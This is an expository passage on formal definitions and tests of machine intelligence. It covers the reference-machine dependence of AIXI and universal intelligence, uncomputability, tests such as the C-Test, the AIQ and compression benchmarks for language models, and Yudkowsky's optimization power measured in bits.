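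With two cycles, the switches can be 00, 01, 10 or 11. If the agent plays 0 and then 0, the environment receives 00, 01, 10 or 11, depending on the switches. If the agent plays 0 and then 1, the environment receives 01, 00, 11 or 10, the same four possibilities with the same weights. The agent's actions therefore cannot affect its expected reward. AIXI assigns every action the same value, so its behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

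This recreates the No Free Lunch result with a universal prior. Hibbard considered such a machine in 2008 and noted that one would be possible if the measure summed over programs instead of environments, as Leike and Hutter's construction does. Leike and Hutter call the machine unnatural. All its programs are longer than $m$ bits, and an agent with a longer lifetime would need a different machine.

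The *dogmatic prior* makes AIXI imitate any computable agent that one cares to choose. Call that agent $\pi$, and let $\xi$ be an ordinary mixture. Leike and Hutter first define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ for as long as the agent does what $\pi$ would do. The first time the agent does anything else, $\nu$ sends it to "hell", where the reward is 0 forever. The new mixture is

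$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small number. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, hell-threatening $\nu$ starts with 100 times as much weight as $\xi$.

While AIXI imitates $\pi$, the two parts of the mixture give the same probabilities to everything it observes, so the odds stay at 100 to 1. If AIXI deviates, it expects to go to hell with a probability of about 0.99. Deviating therefore has an expected value of at most 0.0099, even if AIXI would otherwise earn the maximum reward of 1. Imitating $\pi$ earns the same in both parts of the mixture, so AIXI will keep doing it as long as it expects to earn more than 0.01. It would have to deviate to find out that the threat was empty.

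In Leike and Hutter's example, an agent predicts a sequence of bits and earns a reward of 1 for each correct prediction. If $\pi$ gets only every third bit right, AIXI with a dogmatic prior will do the same, although tossing a coin would get half of them right. Given a row of slot machines, it could keep playing a poor one forever. An agent that plans further ahead has more to lose in hell, but an AIXI that cares only about its next reward would lose almost nothing there, so the threat has no effect on it.

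### What the theorems imply for the score

Leike and Hutter used the dogmatic prior to show that AIXI can score close to the minimum. They kept the measure fixed and chose a computable agent with nearly the lowest possible score. Such an agent exists because a table can store the first moves of an ideal reward-minimizing agent, and discounting makes the later moves unimportant. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior built around this agent imitates it and scores almost as badly.

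AIXI also scores badly when its own prior is sensible but the measure's prior is rigged. Let $a$ be the first action AIXI would take. Suppose the measure puts 99.9 percent of its weight on an environment where taking $a$ leads to hell and any other first action leads to "heaven", where the reward is 1 forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, and every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

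The same method can bring the score of any computable agent, even one that does nothing, within any chosen distance of the maximum. Under a prior that is dogmatic about doing nothing, the best possible agent does almost nothing. The inactive agent's score need not be close to 1, because the maximum under such a prior can itself be low, but no agent can score much higher.

AIXI still has the highest score when the agent and the measure use the same prior, as they do in Legg and Hutter's theory. This result depends on the match, since an AIXI built for a different universal Turing machine may score almost nothing.

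Hutter had also proved that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, a claim that did not depend on the weights. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains this to mean that no other agent can earn more reward in some environment without earning less in another. AIXI can still do badly in the environments that people care about. The book remarks that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car operated by AIXI, since existing systems, unlike AIXI, start with a good deal of knowledge about Earth.

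Leike and Hutter proved that every agent is Pareto optimal if the range of environments includes all computable ones. If two agents, A and B, behave differently in at least one environment, one can build an environment that repeats the events leading up to their first disagreement, then gives a reward of 1 forever for A's choice and 0 forever for any other. A does better than B there, and B does better than A in a similar environment that rewards B's choice, so neither agent is at least as good as the other everywhere.

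Combined with Hibbard's construction, this means that for any two agents A and B that behave differently, some reference machine ranks A above B and another ranks B above A. The first machine can give half its weight to the environment that favors A and almost none to the rest, and the second can do the same for B. Leike and Hutter consider only agents that do not act at random.

AIXI keeps some of its other properties. It still learns to predict how much reward its own actions will bring, though not what it would have earned by acting differently. Bayesian agents also learn to behave optimally if they look further and further ahead and their prior covers only a certain class of environments, in which they can observe the full state and always return to any earlier state.

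Leike and Hutter traced AIXI's trouble to a lack of exploration. An agent that discounts the future has to start collecting reward early, when it knows little and relies on its prior, and it may never explore enough to correct the prior's mistakes. In 2013 Tor Lattimore designed an agent called BayesExp that explores more. Its average performance approaches the best possible in every computable environment, whichever machine supplies the prior. But BayesExp has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It could also meet this standard by falling into a trap, because once an agent can no longer get any reward, it is doing as well as possible. Leike and Hutter left open what a good standard would be.

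### Whether simplicity can settle the choice

Legg and Hutter first addressed the problem by allowing only simple reference machines, for example by limiting the number of states and symbols in the machine's rule table. They expected that switching from one simple machine to another would make little difference to the scores of highly intelligent agents. They also reported that the ranking of their simple agents, such as the random agent and the table learners, changed little across natural choices of machine. They gave no proof or calculation for either claim.

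A limit on size would rule out some of the rigged machines. The chess machine has to contain the rules of chess, and the shortest program for the indifference machine needs more than a million bits if the agent has a million cycles. The dogmatic machine is harder to exclude. According to Leike and Hutter, a translator of about 10 bits is enough to run ordinary programs on it if $\varepsilon$ is one in a thousand. The translator in the opposite direction has to describe the ordinary machine, $\varepsilon$ and the agent that AIXI is to imitate. An agent that does nothing takes very few bits to describe, so a rule against long translators might not exclude this machine. Such a rule also needs a reference machine from which to measure translators, and Leike and Hutter point out that this only moves the original problem of which machine to choose.

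In a 2010 paper, Markus Müller tried to avoid choosing a universal machine by weighting all of them, but he proved that the weights he sought do not exist. As Leike and Hutter summarize the paper, each universal machine simulates another with a probability that depends on the length of the translator. This amounts to a random walk from machine to machine, in which steps that need only a short translator are the most likely. The weights would have been the walk's *stationary distribution*, a set of probabilities that another step would leave unchanged. Machines that others can easily simulate would have counted most.

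Even a natural choice of machine would not explain why simple environments should count more. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, welcome Legg and Hutter's emphasis on a wide range of environments but reject their appeal to Occam's razor. They find the word "simplicity" vague and see no good grounds for thinking that a simple environment or hypothesis is more probable than a complex one. They argue that simplicity and complexity coexist in nature, where elementary particles combine into molecules and galaxies, and organic molecules into cells and mammals. They accept that simplicity can be useful in machine learning, where simple models may generalize better to new data, but this doesn't require the truth to be simple.

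Legg and Hutter give simplicity an exact meaning once someone has chosen a reference machine, so the charge of vagueness applies mainly to that choice. Dominitz and Manski also criticize scientists who use Occam's razor to pick a single hypothesis when several fit the evidence. AIXI avoids this by keeping every hypothesis that fits and weighing them all.

There is also a mathematical reason for some preference for simplicity. Hibbard notes that if infinitely many environments share a finite total weight, the weights must approach zero as complexity increases. But a prior whose weights eventually fall toward zero could still give 99 percent of its total weight to environments of exactly 1,000 bits. Hibbard even suggested that complex environments should arguably count more, because they pose harder questions.

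Dominitz and Manski prefer to begin without weights. In decision theory, a person first eliminates every option that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. Nearly everyone agrees on this step, but there is no single best way to choose among the remaining options. Leike and Hutter's result on Pareto optimality shows that this step would not eliminate any agents in Legg and Hutter's range of environments. To rank agents, one has to narrow that range or give some environments more weight than others.

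Hibbard proposed to do both. He would write the environments in an ordinary programming language, set a minimum and a maximum length for the programs, and use numbers for the actions and observations. With finitely many environments, the weights would no longer have to fall as complexity rises, and the minimum length would prevent a few tiny programs from dominating the score. He meant the numbers to tilt the test towards worlds like the physical one, where similar actions tend to have similar results. This is a reasonable way to build a test, but it gives up Legg and Hutter's aim of basing the measure on computation in general instead of on the world humans know.

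### Treating reward and punishment alike

Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, proposed a different restriction on the reference machine. They let environments give punishments (negative rewards), so that an agent's value in an environment lies between −1 and 1. Every environment then has a *dual*, which is the same environment with rewards and punishments swapped. Every agent also has a dual, which acts as the original would if it mistook rewards for punishments and vice versa. A machine is symmetric if every environment has the same complexity as its dual.

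Suppose going left earns 0.5 in each of two rounds and going right earns nothing. In the dual environment, going left earns −0.5 and going right still earns nothing. An agent that always goes left earns 1 in the original and −1 in the dual, for a total of 0. A learner goes left in the first round, then repeats the move after a reward and goes right after a punishment. It earns 1 in the original and −0.5 in the dual, for a total of 0.5. The learner's dual also starts by going left, but it goes right after a reward and left again after a punishment, so its total is −0.5. The two environments have the same complexity, so the score multiplies all these totals by the same weight.

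Alexander and Hutter proved that on a symmetric machine, an agent and its dual have overall scores of equal size and opposite sign, and every agent that ignores its rewards scores exactly 0. This makes zero meaningful on the scale and prevents an agent that does nothing from outscoring one that earns more reward than punishment on average. A clever agent that pursues punishment gets a negative score, which Alexander and Hutter defend by arguing that the measure is about earning reward.

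The restriction does much less to narrow the choice of machine. Alexander and Hutter showed that anyone can make a machine symmetric by adding one keyword, POS or NEG, to the start of each program. POS runs the program as usual, and NEG runs it with rewards and punishments reversed. Adding the keywords to Hibbard's chess machine gives chess and reversed chess equal weight and still leaves all other environments with almost none. Deep Blue now scores about 0, because it tries to win even when winning brings punishment. But if the environment is a series of games, an agent that works out from the first few results whether to win or lose, and is good at both, would outscore an agent that excels at everything except chess. Symmetry rules out a preference between an environment and its dual, but any other preference can remain.

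### Letting environments vote

In *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, Alexander avoids the weighted sum. He treats each environment as a voter in an election between two agents. An environment votes for the agent that earns more reward in it, or for a tie if both earn the same. The size of the difference has no effect, so an agent gains as much from winning by 0.00001 as from winning by 10,000.

Alexander uses an *ultrafilter* to specify which sets of environments are large enough to win, because counting votes doesn't work with infinitely many voters. The empty set never wins, and a winning set still wins if environments are added to it. For every set, either the set or its complement wins, but not both. The environments shared by two winning sets also form a winning set. This last condition ensures that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C.

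With finitely many voters, Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem implies that, under certain reasonable conditions, one voter must decide every election. A single environment would then determine which agents were more intelligent. With infinitely many environments, there are ultrafilters, called *free*, that give no environment this power.

Under a free ultrafilter, no finite set of environments can decide which of two agents is more intelligent. This removes the advantage of simple environments, but it also means that agent A could outperform agent B in every environment of up to a million bits and B might still be the more intelligent agent. Since people can only test agents in finitely many environments, no series of tests could establish the ranking.

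The ranking also depends on which ultrafilter one uses. If A does better in the even-numbered environments and B in the odd-numbered ones, some free ultrafilters favor A and others favor B. Nobody can examine the alternatives, because mathematicians have proved that free ultrafilters exist but that, unlike a reference machine, none can be written down. Alexander accepted that different electorates may measure different kinds of intelligence. He regarded the ultrafilter as a convenient way to gather many arbitrary choices, including how to discount future rewards, into a single parameter. His comparisons have the advantage that he could prove general facts about them, such as that a certain kind of team improves when better agents replace its members, but the ranking they provide is no less arbitrary than one based on a reference machine.

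### Accepting a relative measure

Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, dependent on the choice of machine, though they thought it might still serve as a gold standard for AI. Alexander and Hutter suggest that this dependence could even be an advantage, because there are many kinds of intelligence. Someone measuring intelligence at chess could choose a machine on which chess-related environments have the shortest programs.

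This position is consistent, but it gives up one of the original aims. Legg and Hutter rejected a discount rate because they wanted a single definition without a free parameter. The reference machine is also a parameter, and it can change the ranking of agents at least as much as a discount rate can. A claim that one agent has more universal intelligence than another is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a machine or a range of machines. The theorems show that rigged machines can produce almost any ranking, but not how often rankings would differ between machines that people would actually choose.

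## What uncomputability rules out, and the tests that approximate the measure

Nobody can compute universal intelligence exactly, even after choosing a reference machine. An environment's weight depends on its Kolmogorov complexity, and no program can compute that for every environment. Researchers have built tests that replace Kolmogorov complexity with a computable measure or that try an agent in a random sample of environments. One of these tests ranked a handful of learning programs much as its designers expected, but nobody knows how far its scores are from those the definition would give.

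### What no program can compute

*The KoLMogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) traces the uncomputability of Kolmogorov complexity to the halting problem. Turing proved that no program can tell in every case whether another program will stop. We therefore can't reliably find a string's Kolmogorov complexity by running programs in order of length until one prints the string, because some programs run forever and we can't always identify them in advance.

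No cleverer method can compute the complexity of every string. Suppose a 10,000-bit program could. A slightly longer program, perhaps 11,000 bits, could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one with a complexity of more than a million bits. Such a string must exist, because there are only finitely many programs of a million bits or fewer. The 11,000-bit program would then print a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction. If the original program were longer, the same argument would work with a much larger number in place of the million, since a larger number takes only a few more bits to write down.

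A program can still approach a string's complexity from above. It runs all possible programs in turn, a few steps at a time, and records the shortest one that has printed the string so far. The record eventually reaches the true complexity, but nobody can tell when this has happened. If the record is 12 bits and a 10-bit program is still running, the 10-bit program might eventually print the string, or it might never do so. If the string is the number of an environment, reducing the record from 12 bits to 10 would multiply the environment's weight by four.

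Computing the score involves two more endless tasks, since the list of environments is infinite and each environment may give rewards forever. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable". If the agent is a computer program, one can keep adding environments, running them for longer and correcting their weights upward. No reward is negative, so the running total never falls, and it approaches the true score.

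It is hard to know how much of the score a running total leaves out. Suppose the environments counted so far have a total weight of 0.6. All the weights sum to at most 1, so the remaining environments can add at most 0.4 to the score. But the weights may well sum to less than 1, so this margin of error need not shrink to zero however long the computer runs. If one agent has a running total of 0.30 and another has 0.25, the second may still have the higher score.

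AIXI's choices are also uncomputable because the expected reward of each action depends on the weights. A computer can improve its estimates of these rewards indefinitely, and if AIXI has a fixed lifetime and one action is better than the others, the estimates will eventually rank it highest. But the computer can't determine when that point has been reached, and if the actions are equally good, the ranking may switch back and forth forever.

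Legg and Hutter add that AIXI would be impractical even if Kolmogorov complexity were computable. With two possible actions and two possible responses in each cycle, an agent looking 50 cycles ahead must consider $4^{50}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible futures. A faster computer would help with this problem, unlike the halting problem, which no computer can solve.

### Whether an uncomputable definition is any use

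Legg and Hutter replied that they were offering a definition of intelligence, not a test. They compared it to the definition of a random sequence. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it has no significant regularity, which means that no program can compress it significantly. Nobody can check for every possible regularity, so in practice people run many statistical tests. A sequence that passes them all may still have a deeper pattern. The digits of pi, for example, pass the usual tests, although a short program can print as many of them as one likes.

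Defining a random sequence as one that passes a particular set of tests would avoid the problem, but someone could then construct a sequence with a regular pattern that passed every test, and it would count as random. Legg and Hutter concluded that it is better to define the concept as strongly and cleanly as possible and then look for better tests of it.

This is a good defence of having an uncomputable definition, but universal intelligence is harder to approximate with tests than randomness is. An ideal can guide the design of tests only if people can tell which tests come closer to it. They often can with randomness, because a program that compresses a long sequence to half its length is strong evidence that the sequence isn't random, and a larger set of tests catches everything that a smaller one does. A single environment provides no such evidence about intelligence, since failing in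 it lowers an agent's score by at most that environment's weight. Test designers also have to replace the weights or leave out some environments, so a larger test gives a more precise estimate of the modified measure, which may rank agents differently from the original.

In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) argues that some bias is unavoidable. A history teacher who is brilliant on historical questions may do badly in physics, so an overall measure has to cover many environments and tasks. Nobody can list them all or measure an agent's ability in untried environments, so Chen concludes that the environments in the test will inevitably differ from the real ones. Chen is objecting to Gamez's 2025 proposal to add up an agent's results over all environments, but the objection also applies to Legg and Hutter's sum.

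The objection is too strong. A pollster can estimate the opinions of millions of people from a random sample of a thousand, and can calculate the likely error. Similarly, a tester who draws environments at random, with the right probabilities, can estimate an agent's average performance across environments that are not in the sample. The estimate will be biased if the tester has to leave out some environments, for example because they take too long to run, or if the probabilities don't match the world in which people will use the agent. A larger sample doesn't correct either problem.

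### The C-Test

Legg and Hutter suggested replacing Kolmogorov complexity with a measure that Leonid Levin proposed in 1973. Levin's complexity, written $Kt$, takes into account a program's running time as well as its length. If $t(p)$ is the number of steps that program $p$ takes to print the string $x$, then

$$Kt(x) = \min_p \{\, l(p) + \log_2 t(p) : \mathcal{U}(p) = x \,\}.$$

Suppose a 20-bit program prints a string after $2^{30}$ steps, or about a billion, and a 35-bit program prints it after $2^{10}$, or about a thousand. Adding each program's length to the base-2 logarithm of its running time gives 50 bits for the first and 45 for the second, so the string's Levin complexity is at most 45. The halting problem no longer matters, because a 20-bit program can improve on 45 only if it finishes in fewer than $2^{25}$ steps, or about 34 million, and one can stop running it after that. Legg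 and Hutter also found this measure intuitive, since people would not usually call a short program simple if it took an enormous time to run.

Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado had already used Levin's complexity in the C-Test, which they published in 1998. It consists of letter sequences like those in IQ tests, and the person or program taking the test has to supply a missing letter. These are four of the items that Legg and Hutter reproduce:

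| Complexity | Sequence | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | a, ?, a, z, a, y, a | a |
| 9 | a, d, g, j, ? | m |
| 10 | a, x, ?, v, w, t, u | y |
| 12 | a, a, z, c, y, e, x, ? | g |

The last item interleaves two sequences. One runs backwards from a (a, z, y, x) and the other skips every second letter (a, c, e, g). In an ordinary IQ test, the designer decides which questions are hard, whereas the C-Test bases difficulty on a formal measure of complexity. The C-Test also uses only sequences that have one explanation much simpler than any other, so each question has a clear answer that is less likely to change with the reference machine.

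According to Legg and Hutter, people who took the C-Test got intuitively reasonable results. In 2007, Legg and Hutter knew of no other formal definition of intelligence that had produced a usable test. Their main criticism was that the C-Test is passive. Test-takers only observe a sequence and can't affect what comes next, so they never have to explore or give up a reward now for a larger one later.

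Constructing the test also takes a lot of computation, because Levin's complexity is computable but finding it can require running a vast number of programs. Legg and Veness report that finding the complexity of a single 15-symbol program for the C-Test required running more than two trillion programs, and that the same method would be completely intractable for many of the longer programs in their own test.

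### Sampling environments at random

In 2010 Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed a test that uses a random sample of environments. They called it an "anytime" test, meaning that one can stop it at any point and still get an answer. Legg and Veness describe its aim as measuring the performance of anything from a computer program to extraterrestrial life without favouring humans. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also suggested that an agent acting at random should score zero, which gives the scale a natural baseline.

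Legg and Veness adopted this baseline in their own test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. They avoided computing any complexities by generating programs at random. Tosses of a fair coin produce a particular 10-bit program with a probability of $2^{-10}$, which is the weight that the definition gives to an environment with a complexity of 10 bits. A tester can therefore toss a coin until it has spelled out a complete program, use the program as an environment, and record the agent's total reward. After $N$ programs, the estimated score is the plain average

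$$\frac{R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_N}{N}.$$

Here $R_1$ is the agent's total reward in one trial of the first program, $R_2$ its total in one trial of the second, and so on. The average needs no weights because short programs come up more often.

This changes the measure slightly, because several programs can produce the same environment and each now adds to its weight, although the shortest adds the most. Legg and Veness also never know an environment's complexity, only the length of one program that produces it.

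Legg and Veness chose BF, a tiny programming language by Urban Müller, as their reference machine because random BF programs are easy to generate. Its eight symbols move a pointer along a tape, change the number under the pointer, read input, write output and repeat instructions. Legg and Veness added a symbol that writes a random number, so that environments could involve chance. In each cycle the program reads the agent's latest and earlier actions and writes two numbers: a reward between −100 and 100, and an observation.

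Legg and Veness dealt with the halting problem by discarding any program that took more than 1,000 steps in a cycle, because in practice a program that runs for too long is as useless as one that never stops. About 90 percent of the programs stayed within the limit. They also dropped the rule that an environment's total reward can be no more than 1, since they could not tell whether a program would meet it. Instead, they gave every trial a fixed number of cycles and counted all rewards equally. They ran each program twice, once with its rewards reversed, so that a random agent would score zero. Alexander and Hutter's POS and NEG keywords served the same purpose ten years later.

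A large sample is necessary because results vary widely between programs. If an agent's results had a standard deviation of 50 points, an average over 10,000 programs would typically be off by about half a point, and halving that error would take 40,000 programs. Legg and Veness made the test roughly four times as fast by concentrating on the kinds of program where results varied most. They also compared agents on the same programs, so that no agent could score higher just because its sample was easier.

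They tested six agents. One acted at random, and another, called Freq, tracked the average reward for each action and ignored its observations. Three used versions of Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent keeps updating a table of the future reward it expects from each action after each observation. The sixth, MC-AIXI, is a practical approximation of AIXI that learns a model of its environment and plans by simulating possible futures.

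In trials of 100,000 cycles, the random agent necessarily scored zero. Freq came next, followed by the three Q-learners in order of increasing sophistication, and MC-AIXI scored highest. In shorter trials every learner did worse, and MC-AIXI lost its lead because its more elaborate model takes longer to learn. The ranking of MC-AIXI and the Q-learners therefore depends on the length of the trial, the kind of parameter that Legg and Hutter had wanted to keep out of their definition.

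Legg and Veness then varied the test by changing the number of symbols on the tape from 5 to 2, 10 and 20, swapping the order of the reward and the observation, and raising the time limit. The results stayed much the same, and the longer time limit had no measurable effect. In another experiment, MC-AIXI scored higher the more futures it simulated. A longer memory seemed to stop helping beyond a certain point, though the margin of error was too large to be sure.

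These results show that a workable test can be built from the definition and that small changes to it do little harm. They are weaker evidence that the AIQ is close to universal intelligence. Legg and Veness tried only one basic reference machine, and the previous section showed how much can depend on that choice. They also searched for the best-performing settings for every agent except the random one, so those agents' scores partly reflect tuning to the test. Above all, they judged the test by whether it gave higher scores to the agents they already expected to be more intelligent. They acknowledged that no experiment can confirm that a test of intelligence is correct.

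Almost 40 percent of the environment programs had ten symbols or fewer, and Legg and Veness found that those with fewer than five did not produce very interesting environments. Once programs reached about 30 symbols, many of the environments seemed incomprehensible to them. A person might therefore do badly on much of the test for reasons that have little to do with what people usually mean by intelligence.

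### Humans against Q-learning

In 2011, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues compared people with a simple Q-learning program. They used small interactive environments with three, six or nine states, in which each action moved the player from one state to another. The connections between states were random, and the rewards and punishments moved among the states along a fixed random path. The researchers estimated each environment's complexity by compressing a description of it with the program gzip. Legg and Veness report that people did no better than the Q-learning program.

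The same Q-learning program could not hold a conversation or find its way across a city. If the test measures general intelligence, people should have easily outscored the program. Legg and Veness suspected that the environments were the cause, because their simple random patterns suit algorithms better than people. They also pointed out that these environments did not come from a machine that can run every program, so the test differed greatly from Legg and Hutter's measure.

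Both points are reasonable, but they make it hard to learn from such tests. Legg and Hutter had left it to experiments to compare humans with learning algorithms. When an experiment found no human advantage, the natural response was to question the test. Yet Legg and Veness counted it in the AIQ's favour that it ranked agents in the expected order. If people accept the expected results and explain away the others, they can't learn from the tests whether the definition matches the ordinary idea of intelligence. To find out, researchers would have to show, independently of the results, that one test is closer to the definition than another.

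### Compression tests for language models

Recent tests of language models again use sequences, as the C-Test did. They rely on the connection between prediction and compression. If a model gives the next symbol a probability of $p$, a suitable code can store that symbol in about $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so a model that predicts well needs fewer bits. In an example from Yoran and colleagues, a language model gives the first number in a sequence a probability of 0.00028, which takes 11.8 bits. By the last number, the model predicts a repetition and gives the correct number a probability of 0.97, which takes 0.04 bits.

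In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff used this connection to define an ideal predictor. It considers every program that could have produced the sequence so far and gives the most weight to the shortest. It predicts well once the sequence is sufficiently longer than the program that actually generated it, but it is uncomputable. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) describes how to predict sequences efficiently if one can feasibly estimate a time-limited version of Kolmogorov complexity.

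Yoran and colleagues designed the KoLMogorov Test to measure compression directly. A model sees a sequence of numbers and has to write the shortest program that prints it. Some sequences come from audio recordings, Wikipedia text and human DNA, and others from short programs that the researchers generated at random. Anyone can check an answer by running it, and the length of a correct program is an upper bound on the sequence's complexity. Nobody knows the shortest program for the audio, text and DNA sequences, so the test can show that one model compresses them better than another but not how close either is to the best possible result.

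The researchers tested models from 2024 on sequences of about 128 bytes. GPT-4o wrote a correct program for 44.7 percent of the artificial sequences and for between 36 and 84 percent of the natural ones, depending on the type. Llama-3.1-405B did so for 33.3 percent of the artificial sequences and between 6.5 and 36 percent of the natural ones. Even GPT-4o's correct programs, after compression with gzip, were on average 33 to 94 percent longer than the gzip version of the original sequence. In a sample of correct programs for natural sequences, over 95 percent just repeated the input in some form.

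Yoran and colleagues also trained a smaller model on a million of their artificial sequences and the programs behind them. It solved 92.5 percent of new artificial sequences, with programs only 56 percent as long as gzip's compressed versions. It solved at most 0.1 percent of natural sequences, so, like Deep Blue, it had mastered one narrow task. It wrote its programs in a special language that is less powerful than a Turing machine, so even a perfect score would not give the true Kolmogorov complexity.

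In 2026 Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, in *SuperARC*, presented a test that they describe as a measure of progress towards artificial superintelligence. They gave language models 100 short sequences of 0s and 1s and asked for a formula that would reproduce each one. The score is

$$\varphi = \delta_1 \rho_1 + \frac{\delta_2 \rho_2}{10} + \frac{\delta_3 \rho_3}{100}.$$

Here $\rho_3$ is the share of answers that merely copy out the sequence, $\rho_2$ the share that list the positions of the 1s, and $\rho_1$ the share of correct answers that do neither. Each $\delta$ measures how well answers of that type compress the sequence, on a scale from 0 to 1, and wrong answers score zero.

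ChatGPT-4.5 had the highest score of any language model, at 0.042. It got every sequence right, but only by listing the positions of the 1s, with a compression factor of 0.419. ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude-4.5 all scored zero because none of their formulas worked. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues interpret this as a decline in reasoning from one version to the next. However, an older Gemini model scored 0.008 by only copying every sequence. A model that looks for a real pattern and fails gets the same score as one that cannot even copy, so a lower score does not necessarily mean less ability.

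The final ranking uses only binary sequences. Models did better on sequences of ordinary whole numbers, which the researchers attributed to memorized formulas. That explanation is plausible, but the ranking still leaves out the sequences on which the models scored highest.

The top row of Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues' table gives a perfect score of 1 to AIXI and to two methods called CTM and BDM. CTM estimates the complexity of short sequences by running a huge number of small programs, and BDM extends the estimates to longer sequences by breaking them into blocks. AIXI is uncomputable, so nobody can have tested it. The researchers write that CTM and BDM "would achieve perfect scores" and excel "by design". BDM also supplies the formula's measure of compression, so the perfect score is little evidence of how the methods would do on a test designed by someone else.

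Both of these tests measure compression, which is only part of universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter drew the same distinction in 2007, when they paired the C-Test with Solomonoff's predictor and universal intelligence with AIXI. AIXI predicts as Solomonoff's predictor does, but also has to choose actions. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues accept that a system could excel at their test without any goal-directed behaviour.

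An agent can compress its history perfectly and still earn no reward. In the alternation environment, where an agent earns something only when it switches between up and down, an agent that always goes up receives the same blank observation and a reward of 0 in every cycle. A very short program could print that entire history, and the agent could predict every signal correctly, but its value would still be 0 because it never tried going down.

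## How optimization power is measured in bits

Optimization power requires only the outcome that something achieved, a ranking of the outcomes it could have achieved, and the probability of each, whereas universal intelligence requires an infinite list of environments. Anyone can calculate optimization power exactly in small cases, but the difficulty is deciding which probabilities to use.

### The calculation

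Yudkowsky first ranks all possible outcomes by the optimizer's preferences. He then puts a *measure* on the outcomes, which assigns a size to every set of them. If the list of outcomes is finite, the size of a set can be the number of outcomes in it. The size of the set of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, including that outcome itself, is then divided by the total size to give a share. The optimization power in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the reciprocal of this share.

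Suppose there are eight equally likely outcomes and the optimizer achieves the second best. Two of the eight are at least as good, so the share is 1/4, its reciprocal is 4, and the optimization power is 2 bits. The best outcome would have given 3 bits and the worst 0, since every outcome is at least as good as the worst.

Counting works in this example because the outcomes are equally likely. More generally, the measure is the baseline distribution, the probabilities that outcomes would have if nothing were optimizing. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a LessWrong post that compares several ways to measure optimization, defines Yudkowsky's measure in this way. If $p(x')$ is the baseline probability of an outcome $x'$, and $x' \succeq x$ means that $x'$ is at least as good as $x$, the optimization power of achieving $x$ is

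$$OP(x) = \log_2 \frac{1}{\sum_{x' \succeq x} p(x')}.$$

Suppose someone wants as many heads as possible from ten coin tosses and can influence the tosses. A fair coin would land heads ten times in a row with a probability of 1/1,024, so ten heads is worth 10 bits. There are ten ways to get exactly nine heads and one way to get ten, so the probability of nine or more is 11/1,024, and nine heads is worth about 6.5 bits. If the coin would land heads 90 percent of the time without any influence, the same results are worth far fewer bits.

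| Result | Bits, if the coin is fair | Bits, if it lands heads 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 heads | 10 | 1.5 |
| 9 heads | 6.5 | 0.4 |
| 5 heads | 0.7 | almost 0 |

In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky considered defining a system's intelligence as the average utility it achieves, and explained why he measured rarity instead. Adding 3 to all of a system's utilities, or multiplying them all by 5, leaves its preferences and the rarity of equally good outcomes unchanged. But it changes the average utility, so the average can't show whether one system does better than another with different preferences.

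An action may have several possible results. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* defines the power of an action as the average power of its results, weighted by how likely the action makes them:

$$OP(a) = \sum_x p_a(x)\, OP(x),$$

where $p_a(x)$ is the probability of outcome $x$ if the optimizer takes action $a$. In the example with eight outcomes, suppose an action gives an even chance of the best and the fourth best. These are worth 3 bits and 1 bit, so the action has a power of 2 bits. That is the same as getting the second best for certain, although an optimizer might strongly prefer one to the other, depending on how much better the best outcome is.

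The average is also above zero for an action that changes nothing. Such an action leaves each of the eight outcomes with a probability of 1/8, but its expected power is about 1.1 bits because every outcome except the worst scores above zero. With a very large number of equally likely outcomes, this figure approaches 1.44 bits. An action's expected power therefore suggests optimization only if it exceeds the average for pure chance.

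### Surprise and entropy

Information theorists call an event's improbability, measured in bits, its *surprise*. Optimization power is the surprise of a result at least as good as the one that occurred, for someone who believes that nothing is optimizing.

Optimization power differs from surprise because it depends on how the optimizer ranks the outcomes. Any particular sequence of thirty fair coin tosses has a surprise of 30 bits, but an optimization power of 30 bits only if it was the sequence the optimizer wanted most. Yudkowsky acknowledged that someone could always imagine a mind that wanted exactly what happened, so there must be some reason besides the outcome itself to attribute those preferences to the optimizer.

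Yudkowsky concluded that highly optimized events are strong evidence of an optimizing process. When he explained this to popular audiences, someone would usually object that creationists argue the same way, saying that a rabbit would be astonishingly unlikely to fall out of a shaken box of atoms. He replied that the creationists are right about the box but overlook natural selection, which keeps some chance mutations, discards others, and has produced rabbits after a few billion years. So a high score may be evidence of an optimizer but not of a mind.

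Yudkowsky also connected his measure to entropy, which measures disorder. If a system could be in any of several equally likely states, its entropy in bits is the base-2 logarithm of their number. Eight equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 3 bits. If an optimizer ensures that one of the best two happens, 1 bit of entropy is left. This 2-bit reduction is the optimization power of the second-best outcome.

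Optimization power exactly equals the reduction in entropy only when the outcomes are equally likely. Ten tosses of a coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time have an entropy of about 4.7 bits. Forcing every toss to land heads removes all of that entropy, but has an optimization power of only 1.5 bits.

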